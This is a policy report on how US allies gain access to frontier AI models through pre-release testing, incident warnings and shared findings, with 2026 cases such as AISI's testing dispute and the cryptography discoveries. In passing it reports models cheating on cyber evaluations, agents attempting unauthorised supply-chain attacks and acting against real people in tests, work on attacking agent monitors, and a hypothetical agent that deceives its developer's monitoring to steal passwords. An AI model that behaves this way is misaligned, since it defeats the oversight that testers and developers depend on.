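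In November access was more open, at least on paper. Fable 5.2 was on general sale, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the less restricted version to vetted organisations in cyber defence and the life sciences. Applicants go through a verification programme whose public description does not mention nationality. Anthropic normally keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. For an allied utility, that could mean leaving a month's record of its security weaknesses with a foreign company. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would run automated misuse checks on data stored in the customer's own systems.

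## Letting allied institutes test models before release

A power company that gets a new model two months late loses time, but a government tester loses the chance to change what the developer releases. Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and within a few months it was testing some of them before release. It seemed to need only the developers' consent until September 2026, when news broke that the White House had asked two developers to delay its access.

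### What testers need and what they give back

Anyone with an account can ask a model to write an attack and see whether it refuses. A tester needs a version with fewer safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off.

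Such testing takes time and computing power. The simulated corporate network that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3 has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The best closed models had completed it six or seven times in ten. A tester with time for only one attempt would probably have concluded that Kimi K3 could not do it.

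Testing safeguards requires more help from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for work it published in 2025, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers also need full logs of what a model did, because cheating can make a high score overstate the model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

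| What the tester needs | If the developer withholds it |
|---|---|
| Early access | The developer learns of problems only after launch |
| A version with fewer safeguards | The tester may mistake a refusal for an inability |
| Safeguard details and tools | The tester has to attack from outside and probably finds fewer flaws |
| Full logs, including the model's written reasoning | The tester cannot easily tell skill from cheating |
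| Engineers who answer questions | A setup error can look like a weakness in the model |
| Several weeks | The tester makes fewer attempts and misses rare successes |

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can withhold everything in the table. If it does, the tester can still use a model as an ordinary customer once it is on general sale, but has no access to a model released only to selected organisations.

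In return, the developer gets free security work. CAISI's researchers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems that could have let an attacker take over the computers an AI agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until the researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents. NIST credits AISI as a partner in the work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

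Governments and the public get something too. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, for example, although very few people could use that model.

### Voluntary agreements and one legal power

AISI has gained access one company at a time. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. None of these arrangements requires a company to give AISI access to its next model.

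CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. Its predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and the companies later renegotiated them to fit CAISI's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that are still unreleased. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* points out. (By October 2026 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".)

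Since April 2024 the two institutes have had a memorandum that commits them to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release that autumn, and then OpenAI's o1 in December. Joint testing suits an ally well because neither institute has to act before the other. But the memorandum depends on the companies, which own the models, and on two governments, either of which can change its position.

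A wider group of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works mostly on methods. Members ran a joint exercise in 2025 on testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. They have since published a list of good practices and open questions, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026. A small country can learn from the network how to test a model, but it still has to get the model from the developer.

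Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to determine whether the model complies with the Act if the developer's documents are not enough to tell. The European Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

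This is much stronger on paper than anything AISI has, but it is poorly suited to testing before release. The Act applies to developers that put a model on the EU market, so a developer that launches first in the United States can probably delay having to comply. Anthropic, for example, initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had no access to it, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

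### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 and said it was working with the US government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. AISI did not get the model beforehand. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI, according to Financial Times sources quoted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). In the same week, however, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI puts in its "critical" category for cyber risk.

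On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

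The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the same White House office had helped persuade OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June.

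The request may have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but the evidence is inconclusive. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the company declined to comment. AISI could test GPT-6 Astra in the week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which is hard to explain if the policy covered every frontier model. OpenAI may have received the request later, or US agencies may have finished with Astra sooner.

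The loss may also have mattered less to AISI than the headlines suggested. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for most of September, it could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 even with full access.

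On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that access would resume for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Neither the White House nor the two companies named in the original request immediately responded when Reuters asked about the report.

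Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
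| The White House asked developers to let US agencies test first | Press reports from unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Unconfirmed inference |
| The White House withdrew the request | Telegraph report, then a British minister on the record |
| Britain gave something in return | No public evidence |

AISI's posts in the two weeks after the reversal covered models it already had. One examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain during the August tests. The posts are weak evidence of whether access had returned, because AISI's results on an unreleased model normally appear only once the developer has announced it.

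### Does expertise work as bargaining power?

AISI has more to offer than most government testers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI has also lost staff and has had no permanent director since its last one resigned. The same report says CAISI has stopped publishing its research, but that seems too broad, because NIST still lists new draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. CAISI may have stopped publishing mainly about American models.

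AISI's methods are also unusual. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, though it still lists awareness of being tested among its limitations. Other AISI teams have built an automated method for defeating the best-defended models and have attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

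AISI also publishes unwelcome results. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer that wants credible outside testing has reason to value that independence, even if it dislikes the finding.

But AISI's expertise gives it less leverage than it might seem to, partly because AISI shares so much of it. Its main testing software is open source, so CAISI and the developers can use it without offering Britain anything in return. AISI also cannot credibly threaten to hide a dangerous flaw from a developer, because British users would be exposed to it too. It could refuse further security work, but then it would lose the access it wants.

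The staff, the unpublished tests and the links to British intelligence remain hard to copy. Those matter most to the developers, who get better safeguards from the work. In September, however, the obstacle was the White House, which was thinking about American security and can call on the NSA for classified tests. The National Cyber Director also has a stake in the American tester. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited him and another White House official to help manage CAISI about six months before October. If so, he was helping to run one of the agencies that would get the first look his office had asked for.

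The reversal came only 17 days after the request became public, which suggests that British expertise may have contributed, but no American official has said publicly that the United States needed AISI's findings. British diplomacy probably helped. Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. It is also possible that American agencies had simply finished their checks.

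Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The September request supports his view of Washington, but his conclusion about AISI is less certain, because developers have their own reasons to want AISI's help and CAISI is small. If Congress gave CAISI a budget like AISI's, McBride's forecast would look much stronger.

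Losing access would also make AISI less useful over time, because its researchers learn by working with the newest models and some would presumably leave for companies that have them. An ally therefore cannot fall back on its testers' skill as it can on its own data centre, which keeps running without the provider's help.

### Testing order, ownership and third countries

Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim, but what it costs an ally depends on the developer's timetable:

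days left for the ally = days from near-final model to launch − days reserved for US agencies

If a developer has a near-final model six weeks before launch and US agencies keep it to themselves for the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI gets 12 days to test it. If the model is ready only four weeks before launch, AISI gets none. If the two institutes worked side by side, as they did in 2024, AISI would have the full six or four weeks. The Americans would give up their head start over one close ally, but they could still keep the most sensitive tests to themselves.

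Ownership of the results is harder to settle. The developer wants to protect its trade secrets and avoid publishing instructions for attackers, while AISI wants to warn the public and its own government. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings already inform work with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts". This statement doesn't specify how much detail a foreign counterpart may see.

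American officials might object most to sharing with a regulator. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI is not a regulator and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Companies wary of the EU's AI Office therefore have less to fear from AISI, unless the EU could obtain AISI's findings and use them to support a fine.

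Other allies will want the findings too. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation. Suppose AISI discovers a reliable way around the safeguards of an unreleased Claude model, and Australian officials ask for the details. An intelligence agency would apply the third-party rule and ask the originator for consent. But AISI, Anthropic and the US government could each claim to be the originator, because AISI made the discovery using Anthropic's model during access that the US government had allowed. Unless an agreement specifies whose consent is needed, a cautious British official will ask both Anthropic and the US government, and Australia may not get an answer before the model is released.

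## Sharing warnings and incident reports about AI

An ally that has not tested a model before release depends on others to warn it when something goes wrong. Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report serious incidents, but only to authorities in those jurisdictions. A government elsewhere learns of an incident only if one of those authorities or the developer tells it.

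### What developers must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health or property |
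| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Foreign governments | Not among the recipients the law names | No dedicated channel | Regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |

California's definition is narrow. It covers stealing or tampering with model weights and losing control of a model, but only if either one injures or kills someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception.

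OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face might therefore not have qualified, since it apparently injured nobody. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have prevented the breach by reacting sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader. Signatories should send a first report within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But the Act applies only to models on the EU market, so an incident with an unreleased model may fall outside it.

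California exempts the reports from its public records law. Officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A lawyer could argue that this list is not exhaustive, but a state official who sent a report to the British government would be taking a risk.

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing warnings and incident reports with an ally. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information but lets the Commission and member states exchange it with foreign regulators under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it could receive anything this way.

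### Following one report to Canberra

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a San Francisco developer discovers that one of its coding agents has deceived the developer's monitoring system and stolen passwords from a Melbourne firm that supplies software to hospitals. The developer decides the same day that this is a critical safety incident. It must report the incident to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

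The California report must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly in plain language. It does not have to list the stolen passwords or the computers the agent used, which an Australian security team would want first.

If California sends the report to Washington on 19 March, a federal agency must decide whether to tell Australia. If the agency handles the report like intelligence and takes the seven working days that American guidance allows for a release decision, Australia would hear on 30 March, 29 days after the discovery.

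That assumes California and the federal agency both choose to share the report. SB 53 allows but does not require California to forward it, and no reporting law requires the agency to release it. If either withholds it, Australia may have to rely on the anonymised summary that California must produce each year from 2027.

The developer could avoid all this by calling the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, on 1 March. If lives were in imminent danger, California would require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the law's wording does not clearly limit that to American authorities. If the supplier in Melbourne noticed the theft first, it could use the reporting channel that California must offer the public, but that would not entitle Australia to see the developer's own report.

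### What cyber agencies already do

Allied cyber agencies share warnings faster. In a joint advisory, several agencies publish an agreed description of a threat, often with technical signs that defenders can search for. In May 2023, agencies from all five Five Eyes countries published one on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American infrastructure networks. Microsoft published its findings the same day, so defenders in every member country got the company's evidence at the same time.

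The United States does not always issue AI warnings jointly with its allies. In September 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models. No allied agency was listed as an issuer, perhaps only because the models were American.

Agencies and companies mark warnings that are not yet public with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

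| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals addressed |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender. This is originator control without the classified networks or legal penalties, and companies can use it as easily as governments. In the Melbourne case, if the developer marked its evidence GREEN and sent it to the American cyber agency CISA, CISA could pass it to its Australian counterpart at once. If the developer marked it AMBER, CISA would probably have to ask the developer first.

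A newly discovered software flaw must be handled more carefully, because a warning can also help attackers. The finder usually tells the maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. The finder then publishes the details.

Governments are not guaranteed advance notice of security flaws. Researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer chips in 2017. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, about the flaws before it told the US government. American officials learned of them from the public disclosure.

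### What the Five Eyes agencies promised in June

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the partnership's cyber agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected it to transform both cyber attack and defence within months, not years. They told business leaders to reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach.

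All of this is advice to companies and other organisations. The closing paragraph calls the partnership "deep and transparent" and describes sharing threat information as critical to collective security, but it does not commit any member to tell the others about an AI incident. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published a follow-up that again urged organisations to act.

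The agencies share threat intelligence, as the law firm blog Alston Privacy notes, so existing channels will probably carry reports of an AI incident that looks like an ordinary cyberattack. They might not carry reports of a model that deceives its developer without attacking anyone, because cyber agencies have less reason to ask about it.

The statement also told defenders to use AI themselves. On the day it appeared, no customer in any of the five countries could use Anthropic's newest models, because the American export-control order was still in force.

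### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most serious warning of the year came when Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The research had apparently harmed nobody, and none of the three reporting laws clearly covers such a discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government anyway, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

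On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA, and CISA told the public in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist a future quantum computer.

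Eight American companies, including Amazon, Apple and Oracle, backed the government's call the same day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Some firms outside AI research therefore probably had advance notice too.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, also responded on 2 December. The next day its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery is "new" and "valid". He would not identify the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

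| Who | What they learned | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them | "Recent months"; exact dates withheld | Their own tests |
| US government | The weaknesses | Before 2 December, perhaps by October | The companies |
| Britain's NCSC | At least that the discovery was valid and affected algorithms in use | By 3 December | The United States |
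| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | At least that the matter was serious | By early December | A briefing |
| European Commission and German cyber authorities | At least the public warnings | By 4 December | Public statements |
| The public | That the weaknesses exist and do not affect the new post-quantum standards | 2 to 5 December | US agencies, the NCSC and the companies |

The October date is an inference. Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since that month, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources said the companies had paused at the NSA's request. The agency may have known of at least some findings by then, or it may only have feared what the research would produce.

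Whitehouse did not say when the Americans told Britain, which makes it hard to judge how well the partnership worked. The NCSC would have had two months to prepare its own systems if they told it in October, but little time if they told it on 1 December. It is also unclear whether Canada, Australia and New Zealand got the same briefing.

The briefing was still useful to Britain. The NSA had left unclear whether its warning concerned a paper Anthropic published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, but Whitehouse could say that the two were unrelated. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office endorsed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

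Britain also kept its timetable, which asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Germany's cyber authorities, by contrast, did not rule out shortening theirs. The NCSC may have had private reasons for confidence, or it may have been satisfied with its plan. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

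### How long to keep the details secret

Anthropic is usually more open when the danger is smaller. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so other researchers could study the work without putting anyone at risk.

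The 90-day routine does not suit the December weaknesses, because no single company can repair them with an update. Thousands of organisations have to replace the algorithms in their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many others will take years. Publishing the method now would help attackers long before most defenders were ready, so the companies have a strong case for withholding it.

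The case for hiding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, but outsiders are already working that out. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. China's codebreakers can read the same guidance. An ally that knew the names could at least decide which of its systems to replace first.

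Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with the standards agency NIST speaking publicly for it instead of the NSA. There is good reason to prefer NIST, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and may gain from a weakness that ordinary users would want repaired. An ally that hears only from the NSA cannot easily tell which of these interests shaped the warning. But the NSA has the established classified channel to Britain, and NIST could hardly have sent this warning as safely.

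The NSA may soon have more control over what information is shared. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering rules that would give it a "first look" at significant findings from AI codebreaking and require American security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports the government's role and said that "who sees what when" was properly the government's decision.

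For allies, a first look would resemble the White House's September request that American agencies test new models before AISI did. It could also exclude allied citizens from the research. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. A British researcher at an American company could then discover a flaw in British systems and need the US government's permission to warn the British government.

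Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics. One of the sources estimated that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this field. Other estimates of the lead are longer, though, and the NSA might reply that a pause also keeps dangerous methods from leaking from American laboratories.

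### The Paris Call

A month before the cryptography announcement, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. France and Canada signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

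The companies' signatures have some value because developers usually have the evidence first and can alert an ally without waiting for a regulator. But the Call sets no deadline, so a company that waited six months to tell France could still claim to have kept its promise. Under New York's rule, a company that missed the 72-hour deadline would risk a fine.

The US government's absence from the Call matters most when a warning touches national security. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting the weaknesses only to the US government. They may still have complied with the Call, since a mathematical discovery may not count as an incident and they may have alerted others privately. But they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and it has not promised under the Call to let warnings reach the French or Canadian governments.

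## Where frontier AI differs from shared data

The rules for shared intelligence fit warnings and test results fairly well, because these are information that an ally can copy and store and the sender cannot take back. The rules fit model access less well, because an ally with hosted access is using a system that someone else keeps and runs. The table lists the main differences and the precedent that still applies best despite each one.

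| | Intelligence and personal data | Hosted frontier models | Effect on the provider's hand | Precedent that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a quarrel | The recipient keeps what it has | The recipient loses the service at once | Stronger | The 2025 cut to Ukraine's live intelligence |
| Useful life | Often years | Months at the frontier | Weaker for one model, stronger over a series | The continuous exchange under UKUSA |
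| Who owns it | Mostly states | Companies with foreign customers | Weaker | SWIFT and CLOUD Act agreements |
| Direction | Border and passenger data move towards the US | Capability moves away from the US | Stronger | The Five Eyes |
| Cost of one more user | Almost nothing | Chips and electricity | Stronger when capacity is short | Arms sales |

### A service that stops at once and ages quickly

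An American official cannot delete a report that has reached Canberra, so Five Eyes analysts decide who may read each paragraph before they send it. A company that hosts a model can take more risks in granting access because it can revoke that access later. That should make access easier for allies to get but less reliable. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days in the June cut-off.

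How much an ally loses when its access is cut off depends on what it used the model for. A power company that used the model to find and repair flaws in its software keeps the repairs, while one that relies on the model to monitor its network loses that protection immediately. An ally that fears a cut-off should therefore do the repairs first.

A frontier model loses its lead in months, whereas an old airline booking may still identify an accomplice years later, which is why DHS can keep bookings for up to fifteen years. Refusing an ally any single model is therefore a fairly weak threat. But an ally that wants to stay at the frontier must ask again for each new model, and the provider can add a condition each time. Treaty-making is too slow to suit this pace. By June 2026, Europe and Canada had spent almost nine years replacing their passenger data agreement after the court's opinion, more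 than twice as long as ChatGPT had existed. An agreement on AI would have to cover models that nobody has built yet, much as the UKUSA agreement covered kinds of product rather than particular reports.

Providers of hosted models can also run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An American provider in that position could serve its domestic customers first without any order from the US government. An ally that had been promised access but had no reserved capacity would have little ground for complaint.

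### Who owns the model, and which way the value flows

Unlike the NSA when it withholds a report, AI developers lose sales when their government cuts off foreigners' access. This gives allies a commercial lobby in Washington that intelligence partners lack. According to RUSI, Microsoft has also promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services there. But lawsuits are slow, and the June cut-off was over in 18 days. A developer can also refuse access for its own reasons, such as protecting its technology.

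The biggest problem with the comparison is the direction of sharing. Europe got its best results, on bank transfers and on Canada's use of passenger records, when Europeans held data the other side wanted, but Americans hold the frontier models.

But a customer has to send data to a hosted model to use it. When a hospital in Lyon uses an American model to summarise patient notes, it sends personal data abroad, and EU law can require protection for those notes essentially equivalent to the EU's own. The passenger-record precedent therefore still applies to what an ally sends to the provider. It is much less useful for what the ally hopes to receive. The Five Eyes, in which the United States supplies most of the material, are a better guide to that.

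### Distillation as onward sharing

Under the third-party rule, an ally must ask the state that supplied a report before passing it to another state. But a model can gain some of another model's abilities by training on its answers, a process called distillation, and no marking on those answers will prevent this. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original technique trained the second model to match the first one's probabilities. Developers now mostly train on the first model's finished text, which any customer can save.

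*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A "REL TO" marking on the original answers would have been useless, because the finished model contains no separate paragraph that a reader could apply it to.

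A provider can hardly screen for distillation in advance, since a query meant for distillation looks like any other, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models. According to the advisory, the companies used resellers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. A reseller in an allied country could serve as such a route, so before widening access, American officials have reason to ask how well an ally polices its own companies.

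The agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China’s Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources deserved much of the credit.

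A technical argument supports the doubters. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, explains that distilled data mostly gets training started. The larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. The essay adds that Chinese companies could hire experts to write the starting data, though at much greater cost. If so, stopping distillation would slow these companies and raise their costs but not end their progress.

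The agencies' dates also raise questions. They place DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also accuse Moonshot of using significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot unveiled K3. That is enough time to collect a lot of answers, but not much time to build a model around them. The public record supports the claim of large-scale distillation but does not establish that distillation was the core of these companies' work, though the agencies may have classified evidence. China rejects the accusations, and its commerce ministry says American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*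 (2026).

Countermeasures can harm allies as well. The agencies advised developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already tried hidden safeguards against distillation. Researchers accused it of misleading users, and on 11 June it apologised and made the safeguards visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. If a provider wrongly suspects an allied laboratory, the laboratory can appeal against a refusal, but it may never notice a slightly worse answer, which is more dangerous than a refusal when the laboratory is checking code for a power grid.

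A provider can watermark its model's answers with a faint statistical pattern, and a model trained on those answers may show traces of it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that this method detects copying only after it has happened. Detection could help the provider show that someone had copied its model, and perhaps justify closing accounts, but it could not take back the copied abilities.

### What allies could use instead

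The most capable alternative an ally can run itself is a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best of them trailed American models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October and, earlier in the year, put the average gap across all abilities at four months (*Open-weight models*).

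Such figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is probably the better guide to new tasks. Headline claims can also mislead. Kimi K3's developer claimed performance in the same class as Fable 5, but in the joint British and American test the model scored 32.2 percent overall on hacking, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took only 93 days to match the level of one American model, but it still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a widely used index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

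Open models appeal to allies as much for control as for ability. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Open models can also be cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

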